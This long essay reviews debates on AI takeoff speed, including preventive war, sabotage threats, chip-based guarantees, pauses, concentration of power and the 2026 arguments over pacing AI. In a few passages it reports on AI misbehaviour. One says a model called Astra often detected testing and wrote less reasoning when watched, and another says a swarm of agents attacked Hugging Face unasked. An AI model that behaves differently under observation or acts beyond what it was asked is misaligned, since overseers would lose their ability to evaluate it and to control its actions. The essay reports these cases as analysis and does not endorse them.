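The rest of the argument works only if the leader can turn its breakthrough into usable power before its rivals notice. Nuclear missiles take about half an hour to cross between continents, while training a new leading model takes months. Winter-Levy thinks that even after a sudden technical advance, armed forces would need much longer to test it, change their plans and train people to use it, especially when a mistake could provoke a nuclear attack.

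Some advances would be easier to hide than others. A country that filled the ocean with sensors or built huge missile defences would give its rivals years of warning. Winter-Levy contrasts this with an AI system that suddenly made much better use of satellite images and intercepted signals that a country had already collected, a change its rivals might not notice.

Governments can also expect a breakthrough without knowing when it will come. Several American companies openly say they want to build AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual work. A rival government therefore has to consider every year whether one of them might succeed in secret, and that worry can be enough to lead it to attack.

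Suppose that an attack would leave the rival with a share *a* of what it now has and end the danger for good, while a successful breakthrough elsewhere would leave it with a smaller share *c*. Let *h* be its estimate of the chance of an unseen breakthrough in any year, and δ its discount factor. If the rival waits, it enjoys its full position until the breakthrough comes. Comparing that with the value of attacking shows that it will attack if

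h > (1 − δ)(1 − a) / [δ(a − c)]

The table uses a discount factor of 0.96 and invented values for the rest.

| What the rival keeps if it attacks | Yearly chance that justifies an attack, if a breakthrough would leave it with 10% | The same, if a breakthrough would leave it with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 3.3% | 17% |
| 30% | 15% | no chance is high enough |
| 15% | 71% | no chance is high enough |

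A government that feared near-total domination by a rival, and thought it could prevent this with moderate losses, would attack even if a breakthrough seemed quite unlikely. It might attack years before any breakthrough, or when none was coming. The speed of a breakthrough would not prevent such an attack, because the government would be reacting to the possibility of one. The danger is much lower if war would be ruinous, as it would be between nuclear powers. It is also lower if a rival's breakthrough would leave the government reasonably secure, as Fearon expects of any state that keeps its nuclear deterrent.

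The calculation favours attacking because it assumes that one attack would end the danger for good. If an attack delayed the leader by only three years, and the rival attacked only once, the yearly chance of a breakthrough needed to make attacking worthwhile would be nearly nine times as high. A rival that kept 60 per cent of what it had would need to see a yearly chance of 29 per cent instead of 3.3 per cent. Doubts about whether an attack would work are therefore a strong reason to expect restraint.

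A breakthrough may be even more dangerous if everyone expects it at about the same date, because a rival could wait and attack just before it, as in Krainin's model. If the breakthrough is visible long in advance, the rival has time to build up its forces, choose its targets and persuade its public. It could also use that time to negotiate, hide its nuclear weapons more securely or catch up, so a long approach is the worst case mainly when the governments have no agreement they could trust.

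An unforeseen breakthrough might not provoke a preventive war, but it could still end badly. The leading state could attack, or use its new power to dictate terms to a government that had never had a chance to bargain. A rival that discovered its weakness late, while it still had nuclear weapons, might feel that it had to use them before it lost them.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a remedy that relies on the fear of attack, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. As Mazarr explains, they expect any state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence to face sabotage by its rivals, ranging from covert interference to physical attacks. If every government knows this, none should dare to try. The report combines this threat with efforts to keep dangerous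 AI away from terrorists and to remain competitive.

This resembles the model by Debs and Monteiro, in which the threat of attack prevents a state from arming if its rival is likely enough to notice. Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat would work for AI. They think neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and nobody could say exactly what degree of progress should trigger one. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might also be able to block the attack, which would give states a reason to hurry.

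Mazarr also rejects the comparison with the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by going first. MAIM would instead require each side to always be ready to attack first on ambiguous evidence.

Reducing what a rival would lose by sabotaging the leader would make its threat to do so credible, but it would also give governments reason to attack projects that posed almost no threat. If sabotage would lose the rival only 5 per cent of what it had, and it feared being left with 10 per cent after a breakthrough, the formula implies that a yearly chance of a breakthrough of about 0.25 per cent would be enough to justify sabotage. If sabotage delayed the leader by only three years, a 2 per cent chance would be enough. The targets could also mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war.

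To reduce the ambiguity, Brundage proposes that governments agree on safety and security standards, check that everyone meets them, and respond to violations first with trade penalties, threatening force only in extreme cases. A state would then know what it had to avoid. But it would still have to believe that if it followed the rules, its rival would not attack, and the rules would address the fear of domination only if they limited how far ahead anyone could get.

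Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the two countries would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind and protect themselves against attack. If the leader protects its data centres, an attack is less likely to succeed, but the rival still has as much reason to fear the result of the leader's work. But if the rival protects its own nuclear forces, a breakthrough elsewhere threatens it less, so it has less reason to attack. It may therefore be in the leader's interest to let its rival's deterrent remain secure.

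### Whether the leader can promise restraint

The leading country could also try to convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. Promises made now are hard to believe because a country with overwhelming AI would face temptations that it doesn't face today, and the penalties for breaking them might seem trivial once the country is much richer. It could also get new leaders, or its current leaders could change their minds.

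Simply spending money to show good intentions would therefore achieve little. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to any American government, and that an aggressive one would gain a further 100 from dominating its rival afterwards. If burning 40 would reassure the rival, a peaceful government would pay it, but so would an aggressive one, which gains even more by avoiding war. The rival therefore couldn't tell from the payment which kind of government it faced.

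A deposit that the United States would lose only if it broke its promise works better. If the deposit were 120, an aggressive American government would lose more by breaking its promise than the 100 it would gain. But if AI made domination worth 1,000, the same deposit would be too small. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many American AI chips in another country, where American companies could use them remotely and the host could seize or destroy them if necessary. They acknowledge that a country powerful enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to take back its chips by force.

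More ordinary measures include giving Congress more say over the use of force, appointing officials known for restraint, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave. Other governments would struggle to check that an AI system followed such instructions, or that the United States had no secret system without them. Weapons that could fire only in response to an attack would be more convincing, but nobody knows how to build them reliably.

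The task becomes easier when the rival is unsure whether it faces a threat at all, because a promise that is far from fully convincing can then be enough to prevent a war. As a rough calculation, suppose the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 20 per cent chance that the United States would gain it this year if it is, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The combined chance is 5 per cent, which is above the 3.3 per cent threshold for one of the cases in the table. If American measures reduced only the last figure, from 50 to 25 per cent, the combined chance would fall to 2.5 per cent and the rival would have no reason to attack.

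If the rival expects to catch up within a few years, the United States needs to keep its promise only until then. Patell and Guest argue that the United States would offer this reassurance to avoid a very damaging war, not as a favour to an enemy.

### Guarantees built into chips

Stronger guarantees might come from the chips that run AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a protected processor attached to each advanced chip. The processor could confirm what the chip had been used for, or block computations that broke an agreed rule. Governments could use these processors to bargain over the growth of power itself, which is enough to prevent war in Chadefaux's model.

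States could use these devices to preserve the balance of power, for example by limiting the computing power used to train a model, giving each side a veto over the largest new projects or requiring the leader to share access to its best systems. They could instead let the leader advance but ban technologies that threaten other countries' independence, especially their nuclear deterrents. Leading states would much prefer the second arrangement because they would keep most of their advantage.

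Lagging states have good reason to refuse a treaty that restricts only listed weapons, because the most dangerous future weapons may be ones that nobody has thought of yet. By the time those weapons appeared, the lagging states would be far weaker and in a poor position to demand new terms. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to press for a balance of power early, while they still have military and economic leverage. This is a milder form of the commitment problem that leads to hard bargaining instead of war, though a government that failed to get a deal might still consider force.

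If the rules could change only with the consent of most or all members, no government could abandon them overnight. A government that wanted to do so would first have to make a new supply of chips without the protected processors, which would take time and would probably be noticed. The shift in power would be slower, and other members could respond to it. If the devices only reported on how the chips were used, a government could stop the reports at any moment, and the others would have much less time to respond.

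These guarantees face considerable technical difficulties. Limits on computing power don't stop researchers from finding ways to do more with the same chips, and a chip may be unable to detect whether it is controlling a drone that carries parcels or one that carries bombs. Patell and Guest note that the technology could take several years to develop. If AI progress is very fast, it might not be ready when governments most need it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, add that civilian and military AI are often practically identical, so inspections strict enough to catch cheating could also expose military and commercial secrets.

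### Talks and pauses

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Patell and Guest's analysis suggests that such talks could reduce the danger but would not be enough to solve the commitment problem. Either government can easily claim peaceful intentions even if it has none, so the other has little reason to believe it. But regular contact gives each side some evidence of what the other wants, and a chance to notice if its own assurances are failing. It also lets them negotiate agreements that either side would be worse off for breaking.

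Talks probably help most against wars that start by mistake. Brundage proposes that governments and companies warn each other before releasing major new models, visit each other's laboratories and do joint safety research. A rival that knew about a new system beforehand would be less likely to mistake it for a bid for domination. Cotton-Barratt also proposes that governments negotiate early about sharing power over AI as well as its economic benefits, because some leaders would not accept wealth in exchange for having no say.

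The two governments might also discuss slowing AI down. Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would help but is less sure about a temporary pause. If some states continued in secret, or everyone rushed to catch up afterwards, the period after the pause could be more explosive than steady progress. A fixed end date could also give a worried government a deadline by which to attack, as an expected jump in power does in Krainin's model. He thinks a well-timed pause could still help if governments used it to reach a common understanding of the danger. They would be safer if they also agreed during the pause on what would happen when it ended, and on inspections to check whether each side was complying.

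## Whether a slower AI transition would leave people more in control

A takeoff that never led to war could still go badly. People might lose control of the AI systems, a small group might use them to take power, or events might move too fast for the institutions meant to deal with them. More time would help with all of these dangers if people used it well, but some of them can also grow gradually.

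### What safety researchers could do with more time

In an early paper on takeoff speeds, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that people should generally push for a slow takeoff. Safety researchers don't know what form the most powerful AI will take, so some of their present work may prove useless. In a slow takeoff, they would have time to study systems close to the dangerous ones. Concern would also spread through society, which might lead people to do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Competitors would have time to catch up, so power would probably stay divided among many AI systems and their owners.

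Cotton-Barratt and Ord were not sure that dividing power in this way would be good overall. It would keep the world closer to the existing balance of power, and safety would not depend on one system behaving well. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found in their model of technology races that closely matched rivals can have the strongest reason to cut corners.

People can want a slow takeoff and still prepare for a fast one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have done 100 person-years of safety work when the takeoff begins. A fast takeoff leaves no time for more, while a slow one allows another 20,000. Ten extra person-years today would add 10 per cent to the total in the fast case but only 0.05 per cent in the slow one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore thought safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast takeoff, even though everyone should be trying to avoid one. In an online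 discussion of their work, a reader asked whether this conclusion depends on how likely researchers are to succeed in each case. It does, since extra work achieves little if a fast takeoff is hopeless anyway, but the reply was that the adjustment should be modest because nobody has robust evidence about how hard the problem is.

Making a fast takeoff less likely can conflict with making one safer. AI modelled closely on the brain would be hard to understand, which would be bad in a fast takeoff. But for the same reason it might be slow to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

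Events have given some support to the argument about studying more advanced systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models could teach researchers so much that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

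But more capable systems can be harder to study. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. An extra year of testing is less useful if the model behaves differently during tests.

### A century of change in ten years

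A faster transition would give courts and legislatures less time for each decision, even if researchers kept every AI system under control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It estimates that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5 times. Together these trends would multiply the research AI can do by 25 each year, compared with annual growth of about 4 per cent in human research effort.

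They think that a 10,000-fold increase in research effort over ten years would be enough for a century of progress, even allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment. At 25-fold annual growth, that increase would take about three years after AI matched all human research effort. The estimate assumes that the trends continue that far, which is the hardest part to check.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the speed by imagining the century since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and riskier course. People would think no faster than before, so it would be like living through the century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

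Fixed schedules would cause delays too. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act. At ten times the usual pace, technology would advance by more than thirty years in that time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

AI advisers could help people make decisions faster and better. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of the hardest problems could sensibly be left to a superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted. But others would arrive before such a system existed, perhaps including engineered diseases or a coup carried out with the help of less advanced AI.

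Some solutions would also be available only beforehand. The clearest example is an agreement to share power. Governments and companies all have a reason to sign one while several of them could still lose the race, but the winner has much less reason to sign afterwards. Slow institutions also need reform before rapid change begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want governments to start work early on the rights of digital beings, if AI systems turn out to deserve any, and on who may own resources in space.

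They argue that people should prepare now, for example by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. They do not claim that a century compressed into ten years would turn out worse than an ordinary one. Governments would need years to make these preparations, so a slower takeoff would give them a better chance of finishing in time.

### A gradual takeoff could still concentrate power

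Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that a ruler could replace them with AI systems and robots that always obey. Someone else might seize an automated army by hacking it or hiding instructions in it. Automating slowly gives little protection once the work is complete, because a vulnerability that took twenty years to build up could be exploited in one night, as with a first-strike advantage.

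Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single company or country could outgrow all the others even in a gradual takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, accepted for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several times since that revolution began. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough.

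A company could build such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's public ones, so it would not have to make more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo estimated a chance of 30 per cent or more that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this way.

He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When research speeds up, a company needs a shorter lead, but its existing lead shrinks too. Suppose a company has 300 secret discoveries and its nearest rival makes 100 a year, which puts the company three years ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival needs less than four months to make 300 discoveries. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 3,000 secret discoveries, which is as hard as building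 a thirty-year lead at the old speed.

If every project relies only on its own discoveries, the leader's head start, measured in time, does not shrink. Kokotajlo compares such projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars along, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

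Kokotajlo still held that a thirty-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era and that leads of a few months to three years are fairly common. He also thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He thought such a company could take over the American government from within, rather than fight it, by using AI to make its lobbying and activism far more effective.

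The correction is therefore reassuring only as long as knowledge spreads. So far it has, and recent leads in AI have been short. But as unreleased systems do more of the research, more of each company's progress may come from work that outsiders never see.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if growth keeps accelerating, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger. An economy six months ahead of an otherwise identical one is about 1.4 times as large if both double every year, but 64 times as large if both double every month.

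### Losing influence without a sudden event

People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and people lose influence they got from it.

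Every step could make sense to the person who took it. A company that kept human managers might lose business to one that did not, and a minister who ignored good advice from an AI system might make worse decisions. The losses of human control could also reinforce each other. Companies that needed few workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws might then make it easier to replace more workers.

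Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxing people's work and 20 per cent from companies run mostly by AI. If revenue from the companies grows by 20 per cent a year and revenue from people's work stays flat, people's work will provide 39 per cent of the total after ten years and 9 per cent after twenty. That share never falls by more than five percentage points in a year, so no single budget would look like a turning point. The government might still treat its citizens well, but it would have less to fear from a strike.

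People would still have votes and own shares, and could ask their own AI systems to defend their interests, which is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. But these rights protect people most when officials have some reason to respect them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that this reason would weaken too.

A slower transition gives voters more elections in which to object, but also more time to get used to each loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have. For instance, a government could track the share of national income that goes to workers and decide in advance what level would lead it to act.

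### The case for an early start

Some people who want a slow takeoff also want it to start soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that OpenAI's strategy is based on the assumption that this combination is the safest. One reason for wanting an early start is the fear of a *compute overhang*, a stock of computing power that developers have not yet used to build more capable AI but could use at short notice. If powerful AI comes early, such a stock has less time to build up.

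A badly designed pause could leave people less in control by making AI progress more sudden. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year, while better methods have made training about three times as efficient each year. Suppose governments banned the training of stronger models for two years, but the computing power available for training and the efficiency of training methods kept growing at those rates. The first model after the ban could use about 20 times as much computing power as the last one before it, about nine times as efficiently. That is a 180-fold increase in a single step, compared with about 13-fold in a normal year. If the ban also stopped research on training methods, the increase would be 20-fold, and if companies stopped buying chips as well, there would be almost no jump.

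A pause in AI development could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends, depending on what the pause covers. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them to build better models, which would make the jump smaller. But AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which favours slowing down, names two problems that would remain even if all training stopped. Companies could prepare training data in advance, and their researchers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

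One objection to starting early is that a breakthrough now would leave a great deal of room for growth afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs could still grow 10,000-fold before they hit limits on power and other resources. A breakthrough that came after developers had reached those limits would be harder to scale up. However, much of the growth would require companies to build factories and power stations first, rather than just use spare chips, and this construction would give others some warning.

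OpenAI has also suggested that governments and companies may find it easier to coordinate if AGI comes early. Sarah Kreps likewise argues for shortening the uncertain period before AGI. A similar argument applies to misuse. If terrorists can already use AI to help them design a disease, each year without better defences is another year in which they might succeed. But a society can speed up work on defences without speeding up progress towards superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, want governments to stockpile protective equipment, track new pathogens and install ultraviolet lights that make indoor air safer.

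Enforcing a slowdown could create its own dangers. The forum writer dsj warns that harsh controls over the resources needed for AI could help bring about permanent authoritarian rule, especially while democracy is in retreat. A government that decides who may use large numbers of chips can use that power against its opponents. This objection is strongest against giving the decision to one unchecked authority and weaker against rules that apply equally to every company.

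### The 2026 argument over pacing AI

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They worried that companies and countries under intense competitive pressure would have no way to slow down together when they needed to.

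The AI Futures Project went further that month and called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. This openness would let outsiders check the companies' work and make it hard for anyone to build the secret lead that he had once feared.

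The group's proposals for the United States alone start with a temporary halt to improving the best models. After that, companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Another rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. The public could then have access to the model before companies used it to build its successor.

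The timing of a slowdown matters as well as its length. The AI Futures Project expects extra time to be most valuable late in a takeoff, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. A fixed limit on computing power would provide most of the extra time too early. The group would therefore prefer that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government set a maximum level of risk.

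In its example, this would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Even then, the average limit would be roughly 1 per cent a month, which the group admits is vastly higher than aviation regulators accept. It also admits that a government could more easily abuse such estimates to punish a company it disliked.

In September, Amodei argued that companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits,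 and that governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic promised to give evaluators this access immediately.

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed out Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

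Slowing down works only if every company is equally willing to wait. 80,000 Hours explains that a company holding back may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to go first even if all agree that slowing down is safer. Since 2025, OpenAI has stated in its safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

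President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *ModelTalk* reports that he also called the campaign a conspiracy. China's state-run newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. These reactions may help explain why many proposals start with companies or a single government, even though their supporters would prefer an international agreement.

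Other critics doubted Amodei's motives or his methods. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replied that those supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thought pacing might be sincere but would also suit the leading companies commercially. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Nathan Lambert objected on practical grounds that nobody can measure the frontier the companies are supposed to pace.

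Amodei (2026) partly answered Karpf at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for legislation that would include speed limits on AI research done by AI. He still thought that stopping development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei's proposal would require a company that trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on computing power, but he did not propose values for them.

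Anthropic has begun with a 14-day waiting period of its own, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. If each generation of models takes 90 days to produce and must be ready before work on the next starts, a 14-day wait slows progress by about 13 per cent and a 90-day wait slows it by half. If AI later cut the production time to ten days, a 90-day wait would make each cycle ten times as long. A fixed wait therefore slows progress most when it would otherwise be fastest, and it sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counted as "much more capable".

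Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security progress. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies had kept releasing new models during the autumn and said they meant to moderate their work rather than stop it.

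Some critics think this is far too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's aim of leading a "race to the top", in which its good practices push rivals to improve their own. He argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead, which also pushes those rivals to build superintelligence sooner. *Being Against Handoverism*, also by Mowshowitz, discusses Boaz Barak's plan to keep control by using well-behaved AI systems to monitor and contain the others. The plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

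In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) disagrees with Amodei largely about how much time safety research needs. He writes that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down.
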